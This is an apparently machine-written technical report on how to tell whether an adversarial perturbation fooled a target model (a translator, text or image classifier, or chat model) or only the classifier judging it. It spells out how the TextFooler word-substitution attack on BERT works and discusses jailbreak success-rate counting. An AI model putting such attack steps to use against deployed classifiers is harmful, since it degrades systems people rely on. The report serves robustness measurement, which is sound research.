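# Telling whether an adversarial perturbation changed the target model's output or only fooled the classifier that judges it

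## Three reasons why a classifier's verdict can change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that is intended to make the model err, such as a few altered pixels, a synonym swapped into a sentence or a string of odd characters after a question. Researchers use these perturbations to test how robust a model is, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack worked. When the model is a translator, an image generator or a chat model, deciding whether the attack worked takes some judgement. In many studies a classifier, itself a machine-learning model, makes that judgement, so its errors affect the reported success rate.

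Two attacks on the same film review changed a sentiment classifier's verdict for different reasons. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, attacked Marian, an English-to-French translation model. Marian translated the original review, "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", as "Inébranlablement sombre et désespéré", which the classifier labelled negative. One attack replaced "desperate" with "upsetting", and Marian produced "Légère et bouleversante, sans fin", or "light and moving, endless". The classifier correctly labelled this positive, so the mistake was in the translation. Another attack changed the review to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", which Marian correctly translated as "Mélancolie et bouleversement inébranlables". The classifier wrongly labelled this positive too, although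 the French is as gloomy as the English.

An automatic count includes both examples as successes because the verdict went from negative to positive each time. Sadrizadeh and colleagues accept only the mistranslation as a valid attack on the translator, and they say the main challenge of their approach is separating the attack's effect on the translator from its effect on the classifier. A perturbation can also change what the correct translation is, which neither example shows. If an attack replaced "inexpensive" with "cheap" in a product review, a faithful translation could change from praise to complaint without either model making an error.

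### From a perturbed input to a success rate

An attack perturbs an input and passes it to the target model, the system whose robustness is being tested. The target model returns an output, such as a French sentence, a picture or a reply. A surrogate classifier, which stands in for human judgement of the output, then assigns that output to a class. The attack counts as a success if this class differs from the one the classifier assigned before the perturbation. For a chat model, the attack usually counts as a success if the reply falls into a class such as "harmful". The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attacked inputs.

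Studies calculate the attack success rate differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe it as the fraction of attacks judged successful, but point out that studies of jailbreaks (attempts to make a chat model comply with harmful requests) actually count goals. One study may judge success on a request from a single reply, while another uses the best of several hundred. For text classifiers, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines the rate as how often an attack can find a successful perturbation of an input, but this definition does not specify how many perturbations the attack tries.

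An attack on an image classifier can be scored without a second classifier to judge the output. The target's output is already a class label, so the experimenter can compare it directly with the label that people gave the clean picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) follows this convention and states the assumption behind it, that small perturbations don't change the true class. Only that assumption is open to doubt, because there is no second classifier that could misread the output.

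A French sentence has no such label. It may be one of many acceptable translations, and someone has to read it to know whether it is favourable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw the same contrast for chat models, noting that misclassifications were easy to count, whereas deciding whether free text is harmful is partly subjective, and researchers now usually leave the decision to another language model, known as a judge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a model can give many different responses to one prompt, so an evaluator must compare whole distributions of responses. These experiments produce too much text for people to read it all. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, used sentiment classifiers because extensive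 human evaluation is costly and impractical, then asked volunteers to check a sample to rule out attacks that flip the classifier's verdict without changing a human reader's impression of the translation.

A surrogate classifier can have two roles. A guiding classifier directs the search for a perturbation, and a scoring classifier determines whether the finished attack counts as a success. One model can do both, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained two and kept one out of the search, which makes it a held-out classifier. The separation matters because many attacks try one substitution after another until the guiding classifier's verdict flips. If the flip is the only stopping rule, the search ends whatever caused the flip, and a weakness in the classifier may be easier to find than one in the translator.

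Translation researchers can also compare texts without a classifier. BLEU, devised at IBM in 2001, measures how many of the word sequences in a candidate text also occur in a reference text, usually for sequences of one to four words, and penalizes candidates that are too short. chrF uses sequences of characters, and combines the share of the candidate's sequences found in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences found in the candidate. Both normally compare a machine translation with a human one. In an attack study, the reference may instead be the target model's own translation of the original input, and a low score then means that the output has changed a lot.

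A similarity score such as BLEU or chrF does not show whether the output should have changed. In the film-review pair, each of the two later translations shares only the word "et" with the original French, so BLEU is close to zero for both the mistranslation and the correct translation. chrF gives the correct one some credit for the stem shared by "Inébranlablement" and "inébranlables", but that overlap is chance, since another faithful translation might have used a different adjective.

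### Two uses of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" has another, more common sense in this literature. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can query it for labels, train an imitation on the answers and craft adversarial inputs against the imitation, hoping they will also fool the original. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) calls the imitation a substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "surrogate" for any model whose parameters the attacker can access and on which the attacker generates adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) uses "surrogate classifier" to mean a local stand-in for the target classifier.

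Such a model imitates the target and is used only to prepare the perturbation. Here, a surrogate classifier is one that imitates a human reader, and its tasks include judging the output. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) use "surrogate" in this sense in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They searched for failures of image generators with image classifiers as "surrogate loss functions", and they warn of false failures that attack the classifier instead of the generator. A poor imitation of the target yields perturbations that fail on the real target, while a poor imitation of a human reader can cause failed attacks to be counted as successes.

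The word "oracle" also has several meanings. Sadrizadeh and colleagues use it for their sentiment classifier, which can make mistakes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reserve it for the labelling that assigns every input its true class. Chouldechova and colleagues reserve it for the success criterion that a judge only approximates. This report instead uses "right answer" to mean the output, or the class of output, that a competent human would accept for a given input.

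### Three questions and eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions separate the causes of a changed verdict.

- **s**: did the class of the right answer change? This compares the perturbed input with the original.
- **t**: did the target's output depart from the class of the right answer? This compares the output with the input that the target actually received, the perturbed one.
- **f**: did the classifier misread the output? This compares the verdict with the class that a competent human would give the same output.

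Only t concerns the robustness of the target model. It matches the definition Goodfellow (2018) prefers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, in which an attacker designs an adversarial example to cause a mistake, and a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour. Human labellers give the best available approximation to correctness in tasks such as object recognition, but in his account they do not define it.

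Each question requires different evidence. To answer s, a person has to read both inputs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning, since many studies ask only how similar the two passages are. To answer t for a translator, a person has to know both languages. To answer f, a person only has to read the output and compare their own judgment with the classifier's verdict.

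The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Suppose that there are only two classes, positive and negative, and that the target and the classifier both handled the original input correctly. The right answer, the output and the verdict then all begin in the same class, say negative. After the perturbation, the right answer is positive if s is true and negative if not. The output lies in the same class as the new right answer unless t is true, in which case it lies in the opposite one. The verdict agrees with the output unless f is true, in which case it is the opposite. Every "yes" therefore reverses the label once as one moves down the chain, and two reversals cancel. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the change of verdict is

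change = (s + t + f) mod 2,

which equals 1 exactly when an odd number of the three are true. For an original in the negative class, the eight combinations are as follows.

| s | t | f | Right answer | Output | Verdict | Change observed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | negative | negative | negative | no | No class changed |
| no | yes | no | negative | positive | positive | yes | The target failed and the classifier read the output correctly |
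| no | no | yes | negative | negative | positive | yes | Only the classifier erred |
| yes | no | no | positive | positive | positive | yes | The target handled a changed input correctly |
| yes | yes | no | positive | negative | negative | no | The target failed unseen, by keeping to the old class |
| no | yes | yes | negative | positive | negative | no | The target failed unseen, because the misreading hid the error |
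| yes | no | yes | positive | positive | negative | no | The target was right, and the misreading hid the changed input |
| yes | yes | yes | positive | negative | positive | yes | The target failed, and the attack counts only because of a misreading |

The film reviews are examples of two of these rows. "Light and moving, endless" is t alone, and the gloomy French with a positive label is f alone. The "cheap" review, faithfully translated, is s alone. Sadrizadeh and colleagues warn of this last case in earlier attacks on translation models, where even a subtle perturbation may change the correct translation and make the attack look stronger than it was.

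The unseen failures receive less attention because an automatic count misses them. The standard example of s and t together comes from image classification. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten "3" that becomes a "5" for human readers after a change of only 20 pixels, while models trained to ignore small perturbations still label it "3". *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already defined such cases as those in which the oracle's class changes and the model's decision does not. A test that counts only label changes would rate these models as robust on exactly the inputs they get wrong. When t and f coincide, the failure is hidden because two errors cancel out. For example, the translator turns a complaint into praise, the classifier labels the praise a complaint, and no change is recorded.

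The parity rule assumes that the classifier judged the original output correctly and that there are only two classes. If the classifier misjudged the original output, a perturbation that leads it to judge the new output correctly changes the verdict even though nothing has failed. This is one reason to attack only inputs that the system originally handled correctly, as the definitions of Tramèr and colleagues require. With more than two classes, two changes need not cancel. A perturbation may change a news item's correct class from business to world affairs, while the translation reads as sport; the verdict then changes although both s and t are true. In general, the verdict stays the same with no "yes" and always changes with exactly one, but with two or three the outcome depends on which classes are involved.

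Some perturbed inputs have no right answer. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues has a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. A perturbed sentence can also become impossible to label, and then it makes little sense to ask whether the target failed. The three questions concern only classes, so a translation that garbles a name or a number but stays negative does not count as a failure. An evaluator who cares about such errors needs another measure.

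For chat models, whether s can be true depends on the choice of classes. If the classes are "harmful" and "harmless", s is always false, since a harmful response should never occur, whatever the input, as Rando and colleagues observe. If the classes are "refuses" and "complies", s can be true, because rewriting a harmful request may turn it into an innocent one that the model should answer. The choice matters in practice because many judges, as Rando and colleagues note, count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless.

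### A worked example

Consider an invented test of 1,000 attacks on a translator, with two classes and originals that the translator and the classifier both handled correctly.

| Combination | Attacks | Verdict changed | Target failed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| t only | 200 | yes | yes |
| f only | 90 | yes | no |
| s only | 60 | yes | no |
| s and t | 30 | no | yes |
| t and f | 20 | no | yes |
| s and f | 10 | no | no |
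| s, t and f | 0 | yes | yes |
| none | 590 | no | no |

The verdict changed in 200 + 90 + 60 = 350 cases, so the reported attack success rate is 35%. The translator failed in 200 + 30 + 20 = 250 cases, so the true rate is 25%. A false positive is an output counted as a successful attack that humans would not count. If the humans are looking for translator failures, there are 150 false positives, 90 from misreadings and 60 from changed inputs. Precision is the share of counted successes that humans confirm, here 200 out of 350, or 57%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes precision, for judges of chat models, as the probability that a positive verdict is a true positive. Recall is the share of real successes that the classifier detects, here 200 out of 250, or 80%.

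The reported rate is ten percentage points too high because there are 150 false positives and only 50 unseen failures. If there had been 150 unseen failures, the errors would have cancelled out and the rate would have been correct, but 43% of the counted successes would still have been false. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the individual successes are real.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can add many false successes to the count. The one in this example is 88% accurate, misreading 120 of the 1,000 outputs. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report similar accuracies, 88.88% and 90.94%, for the two classifiers they trained for French film reviews, measured on a standard test set without any attack. Yet misreadings make up 90 of the 350 counted successes in the example, more than a quarter. Most of the attacks change nothing, and when the classifier misreads an unchanged output,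 the attack is counted as a success. A search that favours outputs the classifier tends to misread could raise the share of misreadings further.

Precision also depends on what the human checkers see. Checkers who read only the French output and say whether it is positive or negative will reject the 90 misreadings but confirm the 60 cases of s alone, because those outputs did change class. They will report a precision of 260 out of 350, or 74%. Checkers who also read the perturbed English and ask whether the French is a fair translation of it will report 57% for the same attacks.

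Recall is harder to measure. Finding the 50 unseen failures would mean examining the 650 attacks that left the verdict unchanged, most of which did nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only on responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, on the grounds that labelling the rest would have used up the budget on uninformative cases. These labels can establish the judge's precision, but they contain no information about the successful attacks it missed.

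## Text and image classifiers: attacks that change the right answer

When the target is itself a classifier, question f does not apply, which leaves s (did the right answer change?) and t (did the target get the new input wrong?). Experimenters usually assume the right answer did not change and keep the original label. If the perturbation did change the right answer, they wrongly count a target that follows the change as fooled and one that ignores it as robust. Studies published around 2020 documented both errors, the first mainly in attacks on text classifiers and the second in attacks on image classifiers.

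The text attacks from that period mostly targeted LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences, and BERT, a language model that researchers retrained to classify text. Their success rates do not carry over to current language models, but the same errors in counting can occur with any target.

### How a word-replacement attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack on text classifiers. It needs only the target's labels and confidence scores.

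1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the target's score for the correct label falls: I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w), where F is that score and X the text. If the deletion already flips the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".
2. **Propose substitutes.** For the most important word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The makers of this table "counter-fitted" the vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart.
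3. **Check the part of speech.** A noun may replace only a noun, a verb only a verb.
4. **Compare the sentences.** A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the text before and after the swap into two vectors. The attack drops the substitute if their similarity falls below a threshold.
5. **Query the target.** If any remaining substitute flips the label, the attack takes the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the target's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

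TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of short film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

Jin and colleagues also had people label 100 reviews from this set that had been altered to attack an LSTM. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. Agreement was 85% for 100 attacked sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. Taken at face value, the review labels imply that s was true for at most 8% of the reviews, and some of that 8% may be inconsistency between readers.

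The sentence pairs are more fragile because a small shift in meaning can change the right answer. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, the first no longer implies it, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that "neutral" becomes the sensible label. A target that answers "neutral" is then correct, but the attack counts it as fooled.

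### How a bad swap passes the checks

TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* uses the pair as an example of an attack that fails to preserve meaning. Every word swap had passed TextFooler's checks, but most readers would probably call the second version negative too, in which case BERT labelled it correctly.

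Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well each check, on its own, could tell a synonym in the right sense from other words. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and sorted possible substitutes with WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by word sense. The word-vector check distinguished antonyms from right-sense synonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.627 on synonyms of another sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair replacement, but "urge" matches "recommend" only in the sense of pushing for something.

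The sentence check did not catch antonyms either. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words with antonyms, the similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, and the threshold used in attacks is often around 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives similar vectors to any two sentences that share most of their words, even when a single changed word reverses the meaning of a review.

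Attacks that do not use the counter-fitted vectors are the most likely to replace a word with its antonym. Some use BERT to fill a gap in the sentence, and "dull" fits the gap in "a ___ film" as well as "brilliant" does. Chiang and Lee found antonyms among the candidate words for such attacks, though only about one in every 300 to 500. But the attack searches for words that flip the label, so it will tend to pick an antonym when there is one.

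They also examined PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Of 26,600 swaps, about 20% were synonyms for the original word in the right sense, and 75% matched a different sense of the word. The swaps were sorted automatically, by meaning rather than by class. A sports report with a badly chosen synonym is usually still a sports report, so the share of correct labels that changed must be well below 75%.

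### Human ratings and stricter thresholds

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* compared TextFooler with an earlier attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to search for word replacements. The 2018 paper had reported that people still classified its examples correctly. The later paper instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set an average of 4 as the threshold. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

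These ratings are compatible with the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. Both attacks broke their own rule, but the ratings don't show how often the attacks changed the right answer.

The re-examination then looked for similarity thresholds at which people would agree that the meaning survived, and settled on 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. It added a grammar checker and reran TextFooler's search on BERT.

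| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR, short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

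Stricter thresholds also exclude good substitutes, and an attack with fewer words to try will find fewer real errors, so the fall does not equal the share of false successes. When the experimenters removed one check at a time on MR, success rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word threshold, to 28.7% without the sentence threshold and to 11.6% without the grammar checker. Most of the fall therefore depended on word similarity, which Chiang and Lee found to be poor at telling right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, so the word threshold probably excluded good substitutes along with bad ones.

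A high word threshold also favours inflected forms of the same word, which lie closer to the original than its synonyms do. The grammar checker is meant to catch these, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Some of the remaining attacks are still convincing. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's label from negative to positive. The altered review still reads as negative, so BERT's error is real.

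Loose checks had also distorted the comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on long film reviews of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack, but TextFooler accepted less similar words. When both used the same checks, the genetic search succeeded more often. On MR, it succeeded on 95.0% of inputs under the loose checks and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's search. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries.

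### What annotators rejected in Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) collected human labels on a larger scale to build a robustness benchmark from five language tasks. The researchers showed each candidate example to five crowd workers and kept it only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. According to the abstract, around 90% of examples changed the meaning or misled annotators.

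The appendix supports a much lower figure, because automatic filters had removed most of the examples before anyone read them. The table gives the averages for five word-level attacks on two of the tasks.

| Outcome for every 100 successful attacks | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed: did not fool the other models | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| Removed: changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0 | 39.4 |
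| Rejected: annotators did not agree on a label | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Rejected: annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 |

The annotators rejected 53% of the film reviews they saw and 71% of the sentence pairs. The label had clearly changed in 18% of the reviews and 26% of the pairs. The annotators disagreed about the other rejected texts, some of which may have had no right answer.

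Even the clear changes include some ordinary disagreement with the dataset. On unaltered examples, the workers' majority vote differed from the official label 5% of the time for film reviews and 15% for sentence pairs. The first filter may also have raised the share of changed labels among the texts that people read. If a perturbation turns a positive text into a negative one, every competent classifier should change its label, so the example passes a test for whether the perturbation affects several models. An attack that causes a genuine error in only one model fails that test.

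Annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler film reviews that reached them but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which misspells words instead of replacing them. Readers can usually recover the original word from a misspelling, but a wrong synonym gives them only the new word to go on.

Other human studies also found that the attacks often failed to meet their own constraints. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most methods fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label properly. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. Such detection is a problem for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it has little bearing on s, since a clumsy review can still be plainly negative, and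 a classifier that labels it positive has made a mistake.

### Images that change class within the allowed distance

For images, the assumption that the class stays the same depends on limiting the size of the perturbation. One common limit, on the ℓ∞ norm, caps the change to any single pixel. With a limit of 0.4, each pixel of a greyscale image can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit on the ℓ0 norm caps the number of pixels that can change.

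Tramèr and colleagues searched within such limits for changes to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that would make people read them as different digits. For each image, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand for each norm.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit. With the ℓ∞ bound at 0.4, alterations succeeded on 37 of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing a median of 25 pixels. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

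One model's designers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no perturbation within the 0.4 bound could change its answer from the original label. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer for many of the perturbed images, since people saw a new digit in 37% of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. The model gave the original label for 96% of the automatic images but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, agreement fell to 12%. A model that always gave the original label would score about the same on both sets.

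This is the opposite of the error in the "baffling motorbike" example, where BERT's new label fitted the new text but the experimenter counted it as wrong. Here, the image classifier keeps a label that no longer fits, and the experimenter counts it as correct. Assuming that the attack left the right answer unchanged makes the text classifier look weaker than it is and the image classifier look stronger.

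It can also rank models in the wrong order. One defended model, Binary-ABS, had a measured accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks at the 0.4 bound. On the automatically generated images whose class had changed for people, its output matched the human label 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models themselves, and those trained to withstand larger perturbations matched the human labels on these images less often.

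Tramèr and colleagues designed these images to change class, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often ordinary robustness tests contain mislabelled digits. MNIST was also unusual because it had models that could withstand such large perturbations. However, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports invalid images in a more realistic test, a standard benchmark that runs a set of automatic attacks called AutoAttack on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its estimates of human performance are based on only three people.

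A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding the nearest labelled example, as Tramèr and colleagues prove. The same argument applies to sentence similarity. A check that caught every change to the correct label would already solve the task the target model is being tested on.

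### Whether an attacker has to preserve the meaning

A real attacker may not care about these constraints. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* acknowledges that some situations call for fewer of them, and gives the example of people who share an illegally copied document. They know it has been altered but don't mind as long as they can still read the content they want. Someone trying to get a text past a filter might even give up some of its meaning. On this view, human similarity ratings measure how close a text stays to the original but not the threat it poses.

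The objection is right about the constraint, since Goodfellow defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, with no mention of an original. But identifying a mistake requires knowing the right answer for the new input, and an experimenter who drops the constraint can't assume it is the same as for the original. If people read the "baffling" review as negative, BERT got it right. Someone therefore has to relabel the altered texts and calculate the success rate from the new labels.

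Counting successful attacks requires knowing the correct class of the perturbed input, and checking that the meaning is preserved does not quite establish this. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Studies of translation handle a related problem by weighing damage to the input against damage to the output, or by checking the class of the altered source text.

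Tramèr and colleagues note that without any limit on the perturbation, it would be trivial to find images whose true class changes while the model's label stays the same. Given an 8, an attacker could present any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8. Such a test measures the model's ordinary error rate, since the original image plays no part in it. Some limit is therefore useful for finding out what a small change can do, but it cannot replace labeling the perturbed image again.

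### Language models as annotators

Early studies had to pay people to relabel texts, so they checked samples of around a hundred or first removed most examples automatically. Researchers can now ask a language model to label every attacked text. *LBA* (2026) tests a new attack for cases where the attacker sees only the target's label and can make few queries. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label the attacked texts, partly to find out whether attacks succeed by changing the original meaning. It also uses human annotators.

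GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR film reviews correctly. For attacked versions, the paper reports a rate called CR of 60.6% to 66.2%, depending on the attack. From the paper's use of the term, CR appears to be the share of reviews that GPT-4o still assigns to the original class. If so, GPT-4o assigned more than a third of the attacked reviews to a different class. In 2019, human readers disagreed on only 8% of TextFooler's reviews from the same dataset, though those came from a different attack on a different target.

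The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. The newer attacks may have changed the right answer more often, or words chosen to mislead BERT may also have misled GPT-4o. We can't tell which from the rate alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes the general difficulty for ordinary texts: when a language model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. Using a language model as annotator therefore raises question f again, this time about the input instead of the output.

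Human labels can still validate such an annotator. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) collected 10,800 labels from three students and found that they agreed strongly with the verdicts of a language model that judged whether answers were correct. That study varied the wording of prompts but included no attacks, so its result may not hold for texts optimised to mislead a classifier. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests a stricter test of whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and whether the same texts are difficult for both. Applying this test to a sample of attacked reviews would help distinguish the two explanations. If people agree on the original label and GPT-4o does not, the attack has probably fooled GPT-4o, but if people are divided too, the review has probably become ambiguous.

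## Translation: weighing damage to the input against damage to the output

Many evaluators compare the translation of an attacked sentence with a human reference translation of the original. A model that correctly translates the attacked sentence then loses points, which makes the attack look stronger.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that without a check on the source sentence, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial". The new sentence means the opposite, so a good translation of it should differ from the old reference, which makes this a case of s alone.

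### How often the old reference no longer fits

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured the problem for targeted attacks, which try to make a chosen word appear in the translation or disappear from it. In one example, an attack made the Chinese word for "sleeping" appear by adding "sleeping" to the English sentence. The new translation was correct, but the attack counted as a success because the reference translation of the original sentence did not contain the word.

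They ran several attacks on 1,418 English news sentences, then used a bilingual dictionary to find successes in which the attack had inserted or removed the chosen word's English counterpart. These invalid cases made up 25% to 68% of successes, depending on the attack. Targeted Flips was the worst affected, and its reported success rate of 46% drops to about 15% when the invalid cases are excluded. Even replacing 30% of each sentence at random counted as a success 54% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of those successes were invalid.

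To fix this, they let the attack edit any word except the protected one. The attack succeeds only if the output contains none of the dictionary's translations of that word, since changing the words around it can change which translation is correct. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded only 11% of the time against the same translator. A correct translation that the dictionary omits would still count as an error.

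This works for attacks on a single word. Untargeted attacks, which are meant only to make the translation worse, can change any part of the sentence, so the evaluator has to estimate how much of its meaning remains.

### The source-plus-target measure

Michel and colleagues propose that a perturbation should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the translation. Let x be the original sentence and x′ the perturbed one, y and y′ the model's translations of them, and r the reference for x. With "sim" for any similarity score between 0 and 1, the measure has two parts:

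- **Source similarity** = sim(x, x′).
- **Relative decrease in target similarity** = [sim(r, y) − sim(r, y′)] / sim(r, y), or zero if y′ is at least as close to the reference as y was.

The attack succeeds if the source similarity and the proportional loss in the translation add up to more than 1, which means the loss in the translation must exceed the loss in the source (1 minus the source similarity). Dividing by sim(r, y) makes language pairs easier to compare, because translations between some languages start out much closer to their references. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and adding them only when a single number is needed.

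Suppose an attack leaves source similarity at 0.85 and cuts target similarity from 0.60 to 0.30. The relative decrease in target similarity is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Adding this to the source similarity gives 1.35, and the attack succeeds. If source similarity is 0.40 and target similarity falls by the same amount, the sum is 0.90 and the attack fails.

The "friendly" example is close to the second case. The two English sentences have a similarity of about 0.39 on chrF, which scores overlap in character sequences, with its usual settings. If the French changes from "il est très hostile", which is also the reference, to "il est très amical", the relative decrease in chrF is about 0.50. The sum is 0.89, so the measure correctly rejects the attack.

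### Which similarity score people agree with

To choose a score, Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, in well-formed language). Each of the 900 French pairs contained an original sentence and its perturbed version. Each of the 1,200 English pairs contained a reference translation and a machine translation, and 300 of the machine translations were of unperturbed sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

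The table shows the correlation between the human ratings and three automatic scores. Like BLEU, METEOR compares words, but it also counts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches.

| Sentences rated | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French: original and perturbed | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English: reference and translation | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, though its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. Even there, a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

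### How the ranking of attacks changed

Michel and colleagues then compared three versions of one attack, each making three substitutions per sentence. The attack uses the translator's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find the swap likely to do most damage. The versions differ in the replacements they allow:

- **Unconstrained** allows any word in the vocabulary. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", with "building" in place of "why".
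- **kNN** allows only the ten words whose vectors are nearest to the original's. It replaced "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate").
- **CharSwap** swaps letters inside the word, giving "Puorquoi", or repeats the last letter if a swap won't work.

They tested these on 12 models that translate Czech, German or French into English. Half were LSTMs and half were Transformers, the newer design behind most current language models. Some read whole words and others read word fragments. The averages for two of the German-to-English models, using chrF for both input and output, were as follows.

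| Translator | Attack | Source similarity | Relative decrease | Sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM, whole words | Unconstrained | 0.724 | 0.255 | 0.979 |
| | CharSwap | 0.844 | 0.249 | 1.093 |
| | kNN | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.937 |
| Transformer, fragments | Unconstrained | 0.715 | 0.251 | 0.966 |
| | CharSwap | 0.871 | 0.184 | 1.055 |
| | kNN | 0.759 | 0.186 | 0.945 |

Unconstrained damaged the translations most on all 12 translators. When source similarity was added to the damage score, CharSwap ranked first on all 12, with sums from 1.03 to 1.10. It moved from last to first on the three Transformers that take word fragments as input. These scores are averages, so they do not show what share of sentences passed the threshold.

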